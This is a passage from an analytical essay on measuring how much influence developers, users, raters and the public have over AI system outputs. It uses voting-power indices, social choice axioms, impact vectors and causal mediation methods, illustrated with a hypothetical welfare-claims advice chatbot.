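The formula works for the three raters, since 2 × 3/4 = 1 + 1/2. For the user, it would give a decisiveness of 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. However, *Success versus decisiveness* proves that the formula holds for every voting rule only if all patterns of preferences are equally likely, and they aren't when the user agrees with the developer 90 percent of the time. The equation that includes luck holds for any pattern of preferences, but using it requires knowing how often the user was decisive, which can't be calculated from agreement alone.

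Braham (2004), in *Essays on Power, Freedom, and Success*, gives the starker case of a slave whose preferences perfectly track his master's. The slave always gets what he wants, but he may have no power at all.

Lukes and Haglund object to calling such lasting agreement luck. They are responding to the political scientist Keith Dowding, who wrote that capitalists are "systematically lucky" because governments in capitalist countries serve them without being asked. Lukes and Haglund reply that businesses constrain politicians just by operating normally, since a government's chances of re-election depend on the economy. Although a single match may be chance, they think one that recurs for decades needs an explanation, which may be power.

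The objection also applies to the user. If she agrees with the developer because it built the product around what customers like her want, she may share in a collective influence that the 0 doesn't reflect. The calculation changed her preference but held the developer's fixed, which blocks indirect responsiveness, as controlling for a mediator would. To include indirect responsiveness, the researcher would have to change the customers' preferences and let the developer react before rerunning the system.

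### An AI system as a voting rule

Votes are yes or no, and what people want from a chatbot seldom is. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, propose a more general description, which treats the AI system as a rule that turns stated preferences into an output:

*f*(*X*, *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ) = *Y*

*X* is the input, such as a user's question. *P*₁ to *P*ₙ are the stated preferences of *n* stakeholders, in any form that allows two outputs to be compared, and *Y* is the output. In the paper's example, the system is a chatbot that helps school pupils choose a degree. The education authorities want it to cover public and private universities, parents' associations want it to mention scholarships, and eight universities each want to promote themselves. A pupil asks what to study if he likes video games.

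Social choice theorists, who study group decisions mathematically, judge voting rules by *axioms*, which are properties a good rule should have. Bachmann and colleagues apply several of these to AI systems.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Anonymity | Who holds a preference makes no difference to its weight |
| Participation | Nobody gets a worse output by stating a preference than by staying silent |
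| Unanimity | The system never gives an output if everyone prefers another available one |
| Majority criterion | The same, if more than half prefer another available one |
| Pareto efficiency | The system never gives an output if another is at least as good for everyone and better for someone |

No chatbot will satisfy conditions such as participation and unanimity every time, so Bachmann and colleagues suggest counting violations. To test participation, a researcher runs the system with everyone's preferences, runs it again without one university's, and counts a violation if that university prefers the second answer. Unanimity is harder to test, because nobody can list every answer the chatbot might have given. As a practical substitute, the researcher can compare the chatbot's answer with the one it gives when it receives no preferences from anyone. If all ten stakeholders prefer the answer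 given without their preferences, consulting them has made the result worse.

These tests show whether a system uses preferences sensibly, but not how much it uses them. A chatbot that discards all ten statements treats everyone equally, so it satisfies anonymity, as Bachmann and colleagues note. It would also pass the participation test, because stating a preference can't hurt anyone if it has no effect. Its answers with and without the preferences would differ only by chance, so the substitute test for unanimity wouldn't detect the problem either.

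To measure influence, the researcher needs a different rerun, changing one stakeholder's *P* and checking whether *Y* changes too. If the chatbot mentions a university in 70 of 100 answers when the university asks for publicity and in 20 of 100 when it asks to be left out, the university's preference changes the probability of a mention by about 50 percentage points. This measure would help with another proposal in the same article, that a group making up a given percentage of the stakeholders should be able to influence at least that percentage of decisions.

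Bachmann and colleagues don't count the company that controls the system as a stakeholder, because it determines *f*. That is reasonable if the aim is to judge how a system treats everybody else, but the company then has no *P* to change, so the framework can't compare its influence with anyone's. Suppose the company limits the chatbot to universities that pay for a listing, and the parents and authorities decide the order in which they appear. Reruns would show that the parents have a lot of influence over the order, but they would miss the company's influence over which universities are listed, because finding that requires changing the rule itself.

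### How well a model serves people, and what they could change

Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, offer a way to put benefit and influence into the same units. They describe a model by its *impact vector*, a short list of numbers that summarises what its choices deliver to people:

*ψ*(*θ*) = E[*α*(*σ*(*α*·*θ*) − 1/2)]

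In every case the model chooses between two answers, A and B, and a list of numbers describes the features of each answer, such as how detailed and how cautious it is.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *α* | The features of answer A minus the features of answer B |
| *θ* | The weight the model gives to each feature |
| *α*·*θ* | How strongly the model favours A, found by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results |
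| *σ* | The function *σ*(*a*) = e^*a*/(1 + e^*a*), which turns that strength into a probability of choosing A |
| E | The average over the questions the model meets in use |
| *ψ*(*θ*) | The impact of a model with weights *θ* |

Subtracting 1/2 compares the model with one that picks A or B by tossing a coin. Suppose there are two equally common questions. On question 1, A is two units more detailed than B and equally cautious. On question 2, A is one unit more detailed than B and two units less cautious. The model gives detail and caution a weight of 1 each, so *θ* = (1, 1).

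| Question | *α* (detail, caution) | *α*·*θ* | Probability of A | *α* × (probability − 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.881 | (0.762, 0) |
| 2 | (1, −2) | −1 | 0.269 | (−0.231, 0.462) |
| Average, *ψ* | | | | (0.265, 0.231) |

On average, the model's choices contain 0.265 more units of detail and 0.231 more of caution than coin tosses would. Participant *n*'s welfare is *θ*ₙ·*ψ*, where *θ*ₙ lists the weights that participant gives to the same features. A nurse who wants detail and dislikes caution, with weights (2, −1), gets 2 × 0.265 − 0.231 = 0.30. A lawyer with weights (1, 3) gets 0.96. A beginner who finds detail confusing, with weights (−1, 0), gets −0.27 and would do better with coin tosses.

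Welfare measures how well the model serves each participant, but it doesn't measure influence, because the developer may have chosen the weights (1, 1) without asking anyone. A participant's influence is reflected in their *option set*, which contains every impact they could bring about by changing their own report while the others' reports stay the same. If the developer asked nobody, each option set contains only (0.265, 0.231), and the lawyer's welfare of 0.96 is due to luck.

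Suppose the developer now consults all three. For each question, the new system picks one of them at random and makes the choice that person would make. Voting theorists call this a *random dictatorship*. The nurse would choose A on both questions, the lawyer A on the first and B on the second, and the beginner B on both. The nurse's option set has four items.

| Nurse reports that she would choose | Impact (detail, caution) | Nurse's welfare |
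|---|---|---|
| A on both (the truth) | (0.083, 0.167) | 0 |
| A, then B | (−0.083, 0.500) | −0.67 |
| B, then A | (−0.250, 0.167) | −0.67 |
| B on both | (−0.417, 0.500) | −1.33 |

The nurse now has a third of the say, and her report can change her own welfare by 1.33. But the best she can get is 0, whereas she got 0.30 from the system that ignored her, where she had what Barry calls luck rather than power.

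Wojtowicz and colleagues use option sets for a different purpose, to find procedures that give nobody a reason to lie. They show that a procedure has this property exactly when it always gives each participant their favourite item from a menu that depends only on the others' reports. In the table, telling the truth does get the nurse her favourite. Using the size of an option set to measure influence goes beyond this result. One measure of size is the range of the nurse's own welfare, and another is the distance between the impacts. The first depends only on the features she cares about, so it suits the question of whose preferences make a difference. But comparing her range with the lawyer's requires a common scale for how much each of them cares.

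### Removing a person or changing their mind

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, ordinary training on pooled human feedback has the same impact as the random draw, which answers each question by picking a rater at random and copying their choice. One assumption is that each question is as common in training as in use. In the earlier formula for raters' odds, the result corresponds to *β* = 1 and a model that gives the answers equal probability before training.

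Their article also considers what would have happened if a participant had never taken part. Deleting someone's data is easier than inventing different data for them, but it doesn't measure the same thing as changing their preference. Suppose 60 of 100 raters choose A, so the model gives A 60 percent of the time. If one of the 60 changes her mind, the rate drops to 59 percent, but if the developer deletes her data instead, it drops only to 59/99, or 59.6 percent. If all 100 choose A, deleting one rater's data changes nothing, while a change of mind lowers the rate to 99 percent. Studies that delete data can therefore miss the influence of people who agree with everyone else.

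Wojtowicz and colleagues applied their calculations to real choices, including those of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers. Ordinary training on pooled feedback, the random draw, and maximising total welfare each left some of these people worse off than a coin flip would have. A fourth procedure guaranteed everyone a minimum. It lowered average welfare because of a small number of people who would otherwise have fallen below that minimum. Leaving out one of them would improve the result for everyone else, so under this procedure some of the people the model serves worst have the most effect on it.

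These results come from estimated preferences, not from retrained chatbots. They also depend on the assumption that each feature raises or lowers a person's welfare at a constant rate. This assumption fails for someone who prefers medium-length answers to short or long ones, unless the features include closeness to medium length.

### Which groups can settle the matter

Influence often belongs to groups, which an index for each participant can hide. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, RAND, 2026) describes decisions in terms of their *decisive coalitions*, the groups that can settle the outcome if their members agree. A coalition is *minimal* if losing any member would stop it from being decisive. Among three raters under majority rule, every pair is a minimal decisive coalition. If the developer decides everything, the only minimal decisive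 coalition is the developer alone.

Moon and Boudreaux are concerned with whether people keep control of collective decisions as AI systems take part in them, for example when a company replaces members of a three-person committee with AI systems. They propose tracking over time how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

| Committee | Minimal decisive coalitions | How many contain no human |
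|---|---|---|
| Three humans | 3 pairs | 0 |
| Two humans, one AI | 3 pairs | 0 |
| One human, two AIs | 3 pairs | 1 |
| Three AIs | 3 pairs | 3 |

The number and size of the coalitions never change, so the rows differ only in who belongs to them. In the third row, the remaining human still has a Banzhaf index of 1/2. But if the two AIs are copies of one model and always vote alike, her vote never decides the outcome. The index reflects only what the voting rule allows, whereas rerunning the actual committee would show what she can change in practice.

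The formal end state in Moon and Boudreaux's model is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. It also matters who belongs to that coalition. If a committee of humans can act only when all its members agree, the whole committee is the single minimal coalition, and nobody outside it has taken control.

The model includes three ways for people to lose control. Humans may leave the deciding group, AIs may join it, or an AI may choose which options the humans see, which Moon and Boudreaux call *agenda control*. Agenda control is the hardest to detect by changing votes. If an AI narrows 50 job applicants to three and a committee picks one, every committee member may be decisive as often as before, although the committee never saw the other 47 applicants. The researcher would need to rerun the shortlisting as well. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux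 says that people wouldn't know about the options an AI had excluded.

He suggests tracking how often humans override an AI's recommendation and how much time they have to decide, and says that he and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" for new models. Override rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret, because they fall both when people stop paying attention and when the AI gets better at recommending what people would have chosen anyway. Occasionally substituting a recommendation that the committee ought to reject would help distinguish these two causes.

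### What reruns can't settle

A researcher can rerun a system only with inputs that someone can change. Prompts are easy to change, and changing raters' choices requires retraining the system, but what a company's managers want isn't an input.

The answer also depends on which combinations of preferences the researcher tries. Under majority rule with 1,001 voters, a voter is decisive only when the other 1,000 are tied. The probability of this is about 2.5 percent if every vote is a coin toss, but about one in 29 billion if each voter has a 60 percent chance of voting yes. The coin-toss assumption also implies that multiplying the number of voters by 100 makes each one a tenth as likely to be decisive, but in American and European election data each one becomes closer to a hundredth as likely.

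The two ways of choosing combinations measure different things. Giving every pattern equal weight shows what the rule would allow if people's views were different, while sampling patterns that occur in practice shows how often a person's view matters given what others actually want. A researcher who reports a stakeholder's decisiveness has to say which method they used. Similarly, Bachmann and colleagues expect the number of violations of their axioms to depend heavily on the test cases, and they call for shared benchmarks.

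The number of runs needed also limits the method. Ten stakeholders with yes-or-no preferences can have 1,024 combinations of views, and thirty can have over a billion, so a researcher must usually take a sample. Sampling is practical for prompts. If the outputs don't vary by chance, running 400 random combinations twice each, with the stakeholder's preference reversed the second time, estimates that stakeholder's decisiveness to within about 5 percentage points. Using the same design for raters would require training up to 800 models. Huang and colleagues trained two models to compare the public's constitution with Anthropic's.

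One rater's influence would be hard to measure even with unlimited money for training. If one of 1,000 raters changes her mind and moves the rate of full answers from 60 to 59.9 percent, detecting the difference reliably would take nearly 4 million answers from each model. Random choices made during training could easily change the rate by more than 0.1 percentage points. Wojtowicz and colleagues derive a formula that estimates, without retraining, the effect of giving one rater's choice slightly more weight. The formula relies on their assumptions about preferences. Like deleting data, it misses the influence of a rater whose probability of choosing A already matches the model's, because it gives zero for that rater. Changing the choices of a few hundred raters at once has an effect large enough to measure, but this shows only the influence of the group.

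## How should a study of a deployed system be designed?

Suppose a welfare agency lets people choose between a quick automated decision on their claim and a slower one by a public servant. A company supplies a chatbot that helps them choose. The company is the developer, the claimants are the users, and the general public pays for the benefits. All three may have views on how readily the chatbot should recommend the automated decision, and a researcher wants to know whose views influence its advice. She can change the chatbot's prompt but not the public's opinions, so she needs both experiments and surveys.

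### Choosing the cases

Each case describes one claimant's circumstances and the terms of the choice. For example, a single parent with rent arrears could get an automated decision three weeks sooner than one from a public servant, but the automated system wrongly rejects more claims. The output is how often the assistant recommends the automated decision in 20 runs.

Cases drawn only from the log of real questions leave out people who never asked. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024), in *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders*, warn that error-prone welfare AI could put people off applying because they fear a false accusation of fraud. The researcher can write questions these people might have asked and put them to the assistant herself. For example, she might draw 200 cases from the log and write another 100 from appeal rulings, the records of advice charities and the agency's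 own rules. She should report the two sets separately, because nobody knows how often people would have asked the questions she wrote.

Refusals belong in the data too. Suppose the assistant behaves like this:

| | Declines to advise | Recommends the automated decision | Recommends a public servant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases where claimants favour automation | 10% | 45% | 45% |
| Cases where claimants favour a public servant | 60% | 20% | 20% |

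The researcher should count refusals as a separate outcome and calculate the other rates out of all runs. The assistant then recommends automation in 45 percent of runs in the first row and 20 percent in the second, where it also leaves far more people without advice. If she drops the refusals, half of the remaining answers in each row recommend automation, and the assistant's recommendations seem unrelated to what claimants want.

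The researcher should also choose cases for their content, not the size of the preference gap, because selecting by gap size can produce the Simpson's paradox that Enns found.

### Asking people before they see the advice

The researcher should survey all three groups on the same cases before anyone sees what the assistant recommends, because the advice may shape their answers. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if they had no firm preference before. If the company cooperates, several of the staff who decide how the assistant behaves can rate each case separately and deposit their ratings in advance. If it doesn't, she has to rely on published specifications and similar proxies.

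She also has to ask claimants. Dong and colleagues surveyed 2,449 people, 987 in the United States and 1,462 in Britain. The American sample matched the country by age, sex and ethnicity, and 20 percent of it claimed benefits. Participants considered 36 combinations in which an AI program was one to six weeks faster than public servants but made 5 to 30 percent more false rejections. For each combination, they rated who should handle the claim on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI program).

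On average, Americans would accept 2.4 percentage points more false rejections for each week saved. But claimants were less willing than non-claimants to accept the AI program in all 36 combinations, by an average of 5.9 points. Only a fifth of the sample were claimants, so the overall average is about 1 point from the non-claimants' answers and about 5 points from the claimants'. An assistant that matched this average would mostly reflect the preferences of people who never use the program.

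Other participants guessed the answers of the group they didn't belong to. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by 6.4 points, slightly more than the real gap, so they apparently expected claimants to want what they wanted. In Britain, where about half the sample received the main benefit, Universal Credit, Dong and colleagues paid people 3 pence for each guess within 5 points. Non-claimants still overestimated by 4.2 points, while claimants were off by a statistically insignificant 0.9. Knowing a claimant, or having claimed other benefits in the past, didn't detectably improve non-claimants' guesses.

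The published version, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, adds a study in which 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did. Claimants' better insight looks less general in this study, because they judged the importance of speed to non-claimants fairly well but underestimated the importance of accuracy to them by 8.0 points, about as large an error as any non-claimants made.

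The size of the gap between claimants and non-claimants is also uncertain, because the two groups answered slightly different questions in the first two studies. Claimants giving their own view read "You are applying for a social benefit", while non-claimants read that someone else in their city was applying. Some of the 5.9 points may come from asking the groups about different people's claims. In the welfare study, everyone should judge the same claimant's case.

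Even with a reliable gap, the groups' influence would be hard to separate. In the study of 800 Americans, both groups preferred faster and more accurate programs. If the effects of speed and accuracy add up, the groups' preferences across the 36 possible programs have a correlation of about 0.99, higher than the 0.94 that made Gilens's data so difficult to analyze. The researcher therefore needs cases that differ in other ways, such as whether the claimant can speak to a person or which records the automated system can access. Dong and colleagues suspect that claimants care about factors that non-claimants overlook, and interviewing claimants before the survey could reveal them.

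### Stated priorities and rewarded answers

A survey could ask claimants how important fairness or safety is to them, or show them two pieces of advice and ask which is better. These methods can give different results. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared people's stated priorities with their ratings of specific answers, using a public dataset called PRISM. In late 2023, 1,396 people stated how much seven qualities of AI answers mattered to them, including factuality, safety and creativity, and then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models on a scale from 1 to 100.

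The survey had no question about length, but length had the strongest association with the ratings. Among answers to the same prompt, one that was a standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher. Lists and headings added 1.9 points, and phrases typical of refusals subtracted 2.1. Cautious phrases made almost no difference (0.05 points), although people had rated the importance of safety at 80 out of 100 on average.

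Whether people's stated priorities matched their choices depended on how the researchers measured each quality. When they used features of the text, such as counting cautious phrases to represent safety, people who gave a quality higher priority did not detectably reward it more. When they used other participants' impressions of each model, people did tend to favour the models that others saw as strong on the qualities they themselves cared about. Counting cautious phrases is a poor measure of safety, so the first result partly reflects the measure and is not good evidence that people don't know what they want.

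Concrete requests were more informative than general priorities about features such as length. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings, but their relative priorities among the seven qualities didn't predict that weight.

For the welfare study, this means asking about the advice itself, with a question such as "Should the assistant tell this person to wait for a public servant?" The researcher can also have claimants choose between two pieces of advice with the same length and layout but opposite recommendations. PRISM's answers weren't matched like this, so longer answers may have scored well partly because they contained more useful information. If the stated and rewarded preferences still differ, she should estimate a slope for each, because an assistant trained on ratings could follow what claimants reward and hardly respond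 to what they say they want.

Wording can also be ambiguous. "10 percent more false rejections" could mean a rise from 30 to 33 percent or from 30 to 40 percent. Dong and colleagues avoided this ambiguity in their third study by stating both the waiting time and the rejection rate.

### When one group's preferences are measured less well

*Reliability* is the share of the variation in a measure that reflects real differences and not random error. Let *T* be a group's true preference in each case and *X* the survey's measurement of it, so that *X* = *T* + error. If the output rises by *b* for each point of *T*, a regression on *X* gives

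measured slope = *b* × variance of *T* / (variance of *T* + variance of error) = *b* × reliability

Suppose the true slope is 0.5 for both claimants and the public, but the survey's reliability is 0.7 for claimants and 0.9 for the public. Separate regressions will then give slopes of 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 for claimants and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for the public. The assistant would appear to favour the public only because the survey measured the public's preferences more reliably.

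Sample size alone could cause this difference. When the AI program and public servants performed equally well, individual answers in the British study had a standard deviation of 28.7 points. If a group's true average varies between cases with a standard deviation of 10, and *n* different people rate each case, then

reliability = 10² / (10² + 28.7²/*n*)

The reliability is 0.71 with 20 claimants per case and 0.90 with 75 members of the public. A representative sample of the population will usually contain fewer claimants than non-claimants, so the researcher should recruit extra claimants until the two reliabilities are about equal.

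She can estimate reliability by splitting each group at random and comparing the two halves' averages across cases. She can then recover the true slope for each group by dividing the estimated slope by that group's reliability (0.35/0.7 = 0.5). This correction doesn't work when both groups are in the same regression and their preferences are correlated. Suppose only claimants have influence, with a slope of 0.5, and the groups' true preferences correlate at 0.8. With reliabilities of 0.7 for claimants and 0.9 for the public, the regression gives slopes of 0.25 and 0.18 instead of 0.5 and 0. The public gets a positive slope because its well-measured preferences help predict the part of the claimants' preferences that the survey missed.

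More elaborate corrections exist, but they can be unstable. Enns showed that in Gilens's data, the choice of correction could reverse which income group seemed to have influence. It is safer to measure preferences well in the first place.

Preferences inferred from a single person's ratings are the hardest to measure. Chen and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to features such as length, separately for two random halves of that person's conversations. The two estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. That implies a reliability of about 0.04 for all the conversations together, so a true slope of 0.5 would appear as 0.02. People did differ in stable ways, but a median of six conversations each was too few to identify each person's preferences.

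Random error in the *outputs* is less harmful because it makes the slopes less precise but doesn't shrink them. Running each case more times reduces this error.

### What the researcher can randomise

Users' stated preferences are the easiest to vary. The researcher can send the system three versions of each case: one includes "I'd rather have a quick automated decision", one includes "I'd rather wait for a person", and one includes no preference. The claimant's identity, circumstances and beliefs about the system's accuracy stay the same.

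If the company or the agency provides a test copy, she can also vary the operator's instructions. She might instruct the assistant to encourage automated decisions in one version and to stay neutral in the other. With 300 cases, three user preferences, two instructions and 20 runs of each combination, the experiment produces 36,000 answers.

Varying the user's request and the agency's instruction together is useful because one can change the effect of the other. Suppose asking for a decision by an automated system rather than a person raises the recommendation rate by 40 points under the neutral instruction but only 10 points under the other. An average effect of 25 points would describe neither situation and would hide the agency's power to limit its users' influence.

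To estimate the effect, the researcher subtracts one rate from the other within each case and averages the differences. She should base her margin of error on how much the differences vary across cases. If the differences across 300 cases average 30 points with a standard deviation of 35, the standard error is 35/√300, or about 2 points, and the 95 percent interval runs from 26 to 34. Running each case 1,000 times would barely narrow the interval, because the uncertainty comes mostly from the choice of cases.

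Measuring the raters' influence requires a separate experiment with small models. The researcher has claimants and non-claimants judge the same pairs of answers under the same guidelines, then trains several models on each group's choices, because even models trained on identical data differ by chance. If the scores of models trained on the same data have a standard deviation of 3 points, then with five models per group the difference between the group averages has a standard error of 3 × √(2/5), or 1.9 points. A difference of less than about 4 points could therefore be due to chance, however many answers each model gives. The result applies only to the small models, and the deployed assistant might respond to raters more or less strongly.

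None of these experiments changes what the company wants, or what claimants want as a group. One claimant's request can affect the advice she gets even if the assistant's defaults took no account of people like her. To estimate the influence of the company and of claimants as a group, the researcher has to regress the outputs on their surveyed preferences. The researcher should control for common causes such as press coverage, and leave out mediators until after estimating the total effect.

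The researcher should register all these choices before collecting data. Dong and colleagues registered three predictions for their British study. The results supported only the prediction that non-claimants would misjudge what claimants want.

### Why randomising the preference doesn't identify the indirect effect

Suppose the company runs a trial in which a staff member reads each request and decides how strongly the assistant should encourage the automated decision. A claimant's stated preference can now influence the advice directly, through the prompt, and indirectly, through the staff member's decision. The researcher randomises the stated preference and records the staff member's decision.

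Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, set out what she must assume to estimate the indirect part. In this trial, their assumptions amount to the following:

- Nothing unmeasured affects both the claimant's stated preference and either the staff's choice or the advice.
- Among requests with the same stated preference and the same measured background, nothing unmeasured affects both the staff's choice and the advice.
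- No common cause of the staff's choice and the advice is itself a result of the stated preference. Measuring such a factor doesn't generally solve the problem.
- Every choice the staff might make has some chance of occurring with every stated preference.
- A given instruction has the same effect on the advice however it came about.

Randomising the stated preference secures the first assumption but not the second, because the staff still decide for their own reasons. They may encourage automation for simple claims, and the model may also favour automation for simple claims, whatever the staff tell it. Let *P* be the claimant's stated preference, *U* the simplicity of the claim, *D* the strength of the staff's encouragement and *Y* the advice:

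*D* = 0.5*P* + 0.6*U* + error

*Y* = 0.1*P* + 0.3*D* + 0.6*U* + error

*P* and *U* each have a variance of 1 and are unrelated, since the researcher randomised *P*. The errors have variances of 0.64 and 0.334, which gives *D* and *Y* a variance of 1 each among requests with the same *P*. If she doesn't measure *U*, she gets these results:

| Effect of the stated preference | True value | Estimate without *U* |
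|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.10 | −0.08 |
| Indirect, through the staff | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.5 × 0.66 = 0.33 |
| Total | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Randomisation makes the estimate of the total effect correct, but its split into direct and indirect effects is wrong. Simple claims get both more encouragement and more favourable advice, so the regression estimates the staff's effect as 0.66 instead of 0.3. The estimated direct effect is therefore negative, which wrongly implies that the model tends to go against what claimants ask.

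Imai and colleagues illustrate the same problem with an experiment in which 136 students watched one of two versions of a news story about a Ku Klux Klan rally. Students whose version presented the rally as a threat to public order were 0.54 points less tolerant of the Klan, though the difference could be due to chance. The usual analysis attributes 0.51 of this to their greater concern about public order. But the researchers randomised only the news story, and conservative students might have been both more worried about order and more sympathetic to the Klan.

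Randomising the staff's choices as well would give the true effect of their encouragement, but combining the two experiments can still give the wrong indirect effect. Suppose that in half the cases the claimant's preference changes the instruction, but the instruction doesn't affect the advice. In the other half, the instruction would affect the advice, but the preference doesn't change the instruction. Each link works in half the cases, so multiplying the averages gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The true indirect effect is 0, because the two links never work in the same case. *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis* (2012) likewise notes that randomisation can't enforce the second assumption.

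The natural indirect effect depends on a combination that never occurs by itself: the advice to a claimant who wants a person, given the instruction that staff would have written had the claimant wanted automation. Nobody can observe such a combination in a study of students, but a researcher can create it with a chatbot. She can show one version of the request to one randomly chosen staff member and the other version to another, then paste either instruction into either prompt and run all four combinations. This works only if the staff's whole effect passes through text that the researcher can copy. If the developer responds to claimants by retraining the model, the researcher must rely on the same assumptions as in a study of people.

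### How much hidden confounding would overturn the result?

When the second assumption is in doubt, Imai and colleagues recommend calculating what the indirect effect would be at different levels of hidden confounding. They measure it by *ρ*, the correlation between the error in the equation for the staff's choice and the error in the equation for the advice. If nothing unmeasured affects both, *ρ* is 0. In the welfare example, their formula becomes

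indirect effect = 0.5 × [0.66 − *ρ* × √((1 − 0.66²)/(1 − *ρ*²))]

The 0.5 is the effect of the stated preference on the staff's choice, and the 0.66 is the correlation between the staff's choice and the advice among requests with the same stated preference.

| *ρ* | Indirect effect |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 0.43 (the true value here) | 0.15 |
| 0.66 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −0.17 |

The researcher can't estimate *ρ* from her data, which would look the same whatever its value, so she has to judge whether 0.66 is plausible. The square of *ρ* is the share of the unexplained variation in the staff's choices that the hidden factor accounts for, multiplied by the share it accounts for in the advice. To eliminate the indirect effect, a factor that mattered equally for both would have to account for 66 percent of each. The simplicity of the claim accounts for 36 percent in the choices and 52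 percent in the advice, so it explains some of the apparent effect but not all of it.

The calculation covers only hidden factors that existed before the claimant stated a preference. It would miss, for example, detail that a claimant added to her request because she wanted a person to read it, if that detail affected both the staff and the model.

A similar check applies to the public's influence, where even the preference isn't randomised. A hidden factor changes the estimated slope by the amount the factor rises with each extra point of public support, multiplied by the amount the advice rises with each unit of the factor. Suppose the slope is 0.40 after controlling for press coverage, which lowered it by 0.10. To account for the whole remaining slope, a hidden factor would have to change it by 0.40, four times as much as press coverage did. That is some reassurance, though the factors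 a researcher thinks to measure aren't always the strongest.

### When the assistant changes what claimants want

Kanwal and Tran argue that people partly form their preferences by using technology, so AI developers can't treat those preferences as fixed targets. In the welfare study, claimants who have used the assistant for six months may have come to like automated decisions because the assistant kept recommending them, which would reverse the direction of causation.

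Measuring the same people before and after shows whether their preferences changed, but the assistant might not be the reason. A group without access helps to settle this. If the agency introduces the assistant region by region, it can choose the order at random and survey both groups at the same times. Here are some invented results, with willingness to accept an automated decision on a scale from 0 to 100:

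| | Before release | Six months later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants with access | 45 | 60 | +15 |
| Claimants without access | 45 | 50 | +5 |

Something else, perhaps the news, moved both groups by 5 points, and the assistant moved its users by another 10. Suppose the assistant recommended the automated decision 65 percent of the time throughout. A researcher who surveyed users only at the end would compare that 65 percent with the users' 60 percent and might conclude that the company had listened to claimants.

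The estimate of 10 points is too low if claimants without access hear the advice from those who have it. The first survey can also change later answers, because people often construct a preference when asked for one, as Kanwal and Tran point out. The researcher can check for this by surveying some claimants only at the end.

Claimants' new preferences may still influence the next version of the assistant. To estimate that influence, a researcher has to control for the current version's advice, which is a confounder. If the assistant has been in use for years and nobody surveyed claimants beforehand, surveying new claimants who have never used it is the best available substitute.

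### Matching the claim to the design

The table lists the minimum design for each claim a researcher might make about the assistant. Every design also needs a defined sample of cases that includes refusals.

| Claim | Minimum design |
|---|---|
| The advice matches what claimants want | Claimants' own preferences, measured on the same scale as the advice |
| The advice varies with what claimants want | Preferences that differ across many cases, measured with known reliability |
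| A claimant's stated preference changes her advice | The same case with randomly assigned preferences, and her identity and beliefs held fixed |
| The agency's instructions change the advice | The same cases under randomly assigned instructions |
| Raters' preferences change a model's advice | Several models trained on each group's judgements of the same answers, under the same guidelines |
| Claimants as a group influence the advice more than the public does | Comparable and equally reliable measures, cases on which the groups' preferences aren't too closely correlated, controls for common causes, and a test for hidden confounding |
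| Claimants influence the advice through the company's staff | Randomly assigned stated preferences, a record of the staff's choices, and either a sensitivity analysis or reruns with swapped instructions |
| The assistant changed what claimants want | Surveys before and after release, and a randomly chosen group without access |
| One claimant's preference decides the outcome with a given probability (her decisiveness) | Reruns that reverse her preference and hold everyone else's fixed, over a stated set of combinations |

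## Does it matter which kind of responsiveness a system shows?

Someone who asks a chatbot how much paracetamol is safe wants a correct answer. She probably doesn't care whether the company provided it to please its users, to satisfy a regulator or because its staff thought it right. If only results matter, then whenever an AI system gives people what they want, it makes no difference whether their preferences influenced what it did.

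### The case for judging by results

Exercising influence takes effort, because people have to inform themselves, decide what they want and say so. Most people would rather have a good product, such as a dishwasher, than help design it.

*Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (Enns, 2015) comes closest to providing evidence that people can do well without influence. Enns took the policies on which support among middle-income and affluent Americans differed by more than 10 points. He predicted each policy's chance of adoption if politicians had followed the middle as closely as Gilens thought they followed the affluent. For 66 percent of these policies, the result fell within the margin of error of the prediction based on affluent support. The remaining policies made up only 6 percent of all those in the data.

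This support is weaker than it seems because the prediction has a wide margin of error, which makes it compatible with many different outcomes. The calculation also uses Gilens's slope of 0.47 for the affluent, which comes from the method that Enns later criticised for introducing Simpson's paradox.

The result also depends on the groups wanting similar things. When Enns compared strong Democrats with strong Republicans, following one party instead of the other put the prediction outside the margin of error for 55 percent of policies. A developer and its users may agree on most things, as middle-income and affluent Americans do, but the developer may agree less with users in another country.

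People may also have bad reasons for wanting what they get. Enns suggests that uniform political messages or entrenched power may keep people from considering their own economic interests when they state a preference. Someone who judges systems by their results can reply that a system should serve people well, whatever they say they want. This view is more plausible, but under it, checking whether outputs match stated preferences would no longer show whether a system meets the standard.

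### When circumstances change

Gilens and Page described ordinary citizens who get their way as "coincident beneficiaries rather than causes of the victory". Such citizens have no protection if the coincidence ends. In the media example, the observed slope was 0.628, but a one-unit rise in the public's preference alone moves the output by only 0.40. If the developer stops responding to the public, the same rise moves it by 0.10.

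| Effect of the public's preference on the developer's | Observed slope | Public's influence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.628 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.478 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.328 | 0.10 |

Between the top and bottom rows, the public loses three quarters of its influence, but the observed slope falls by only about half, because the spurious part (0.228) doesn't change.

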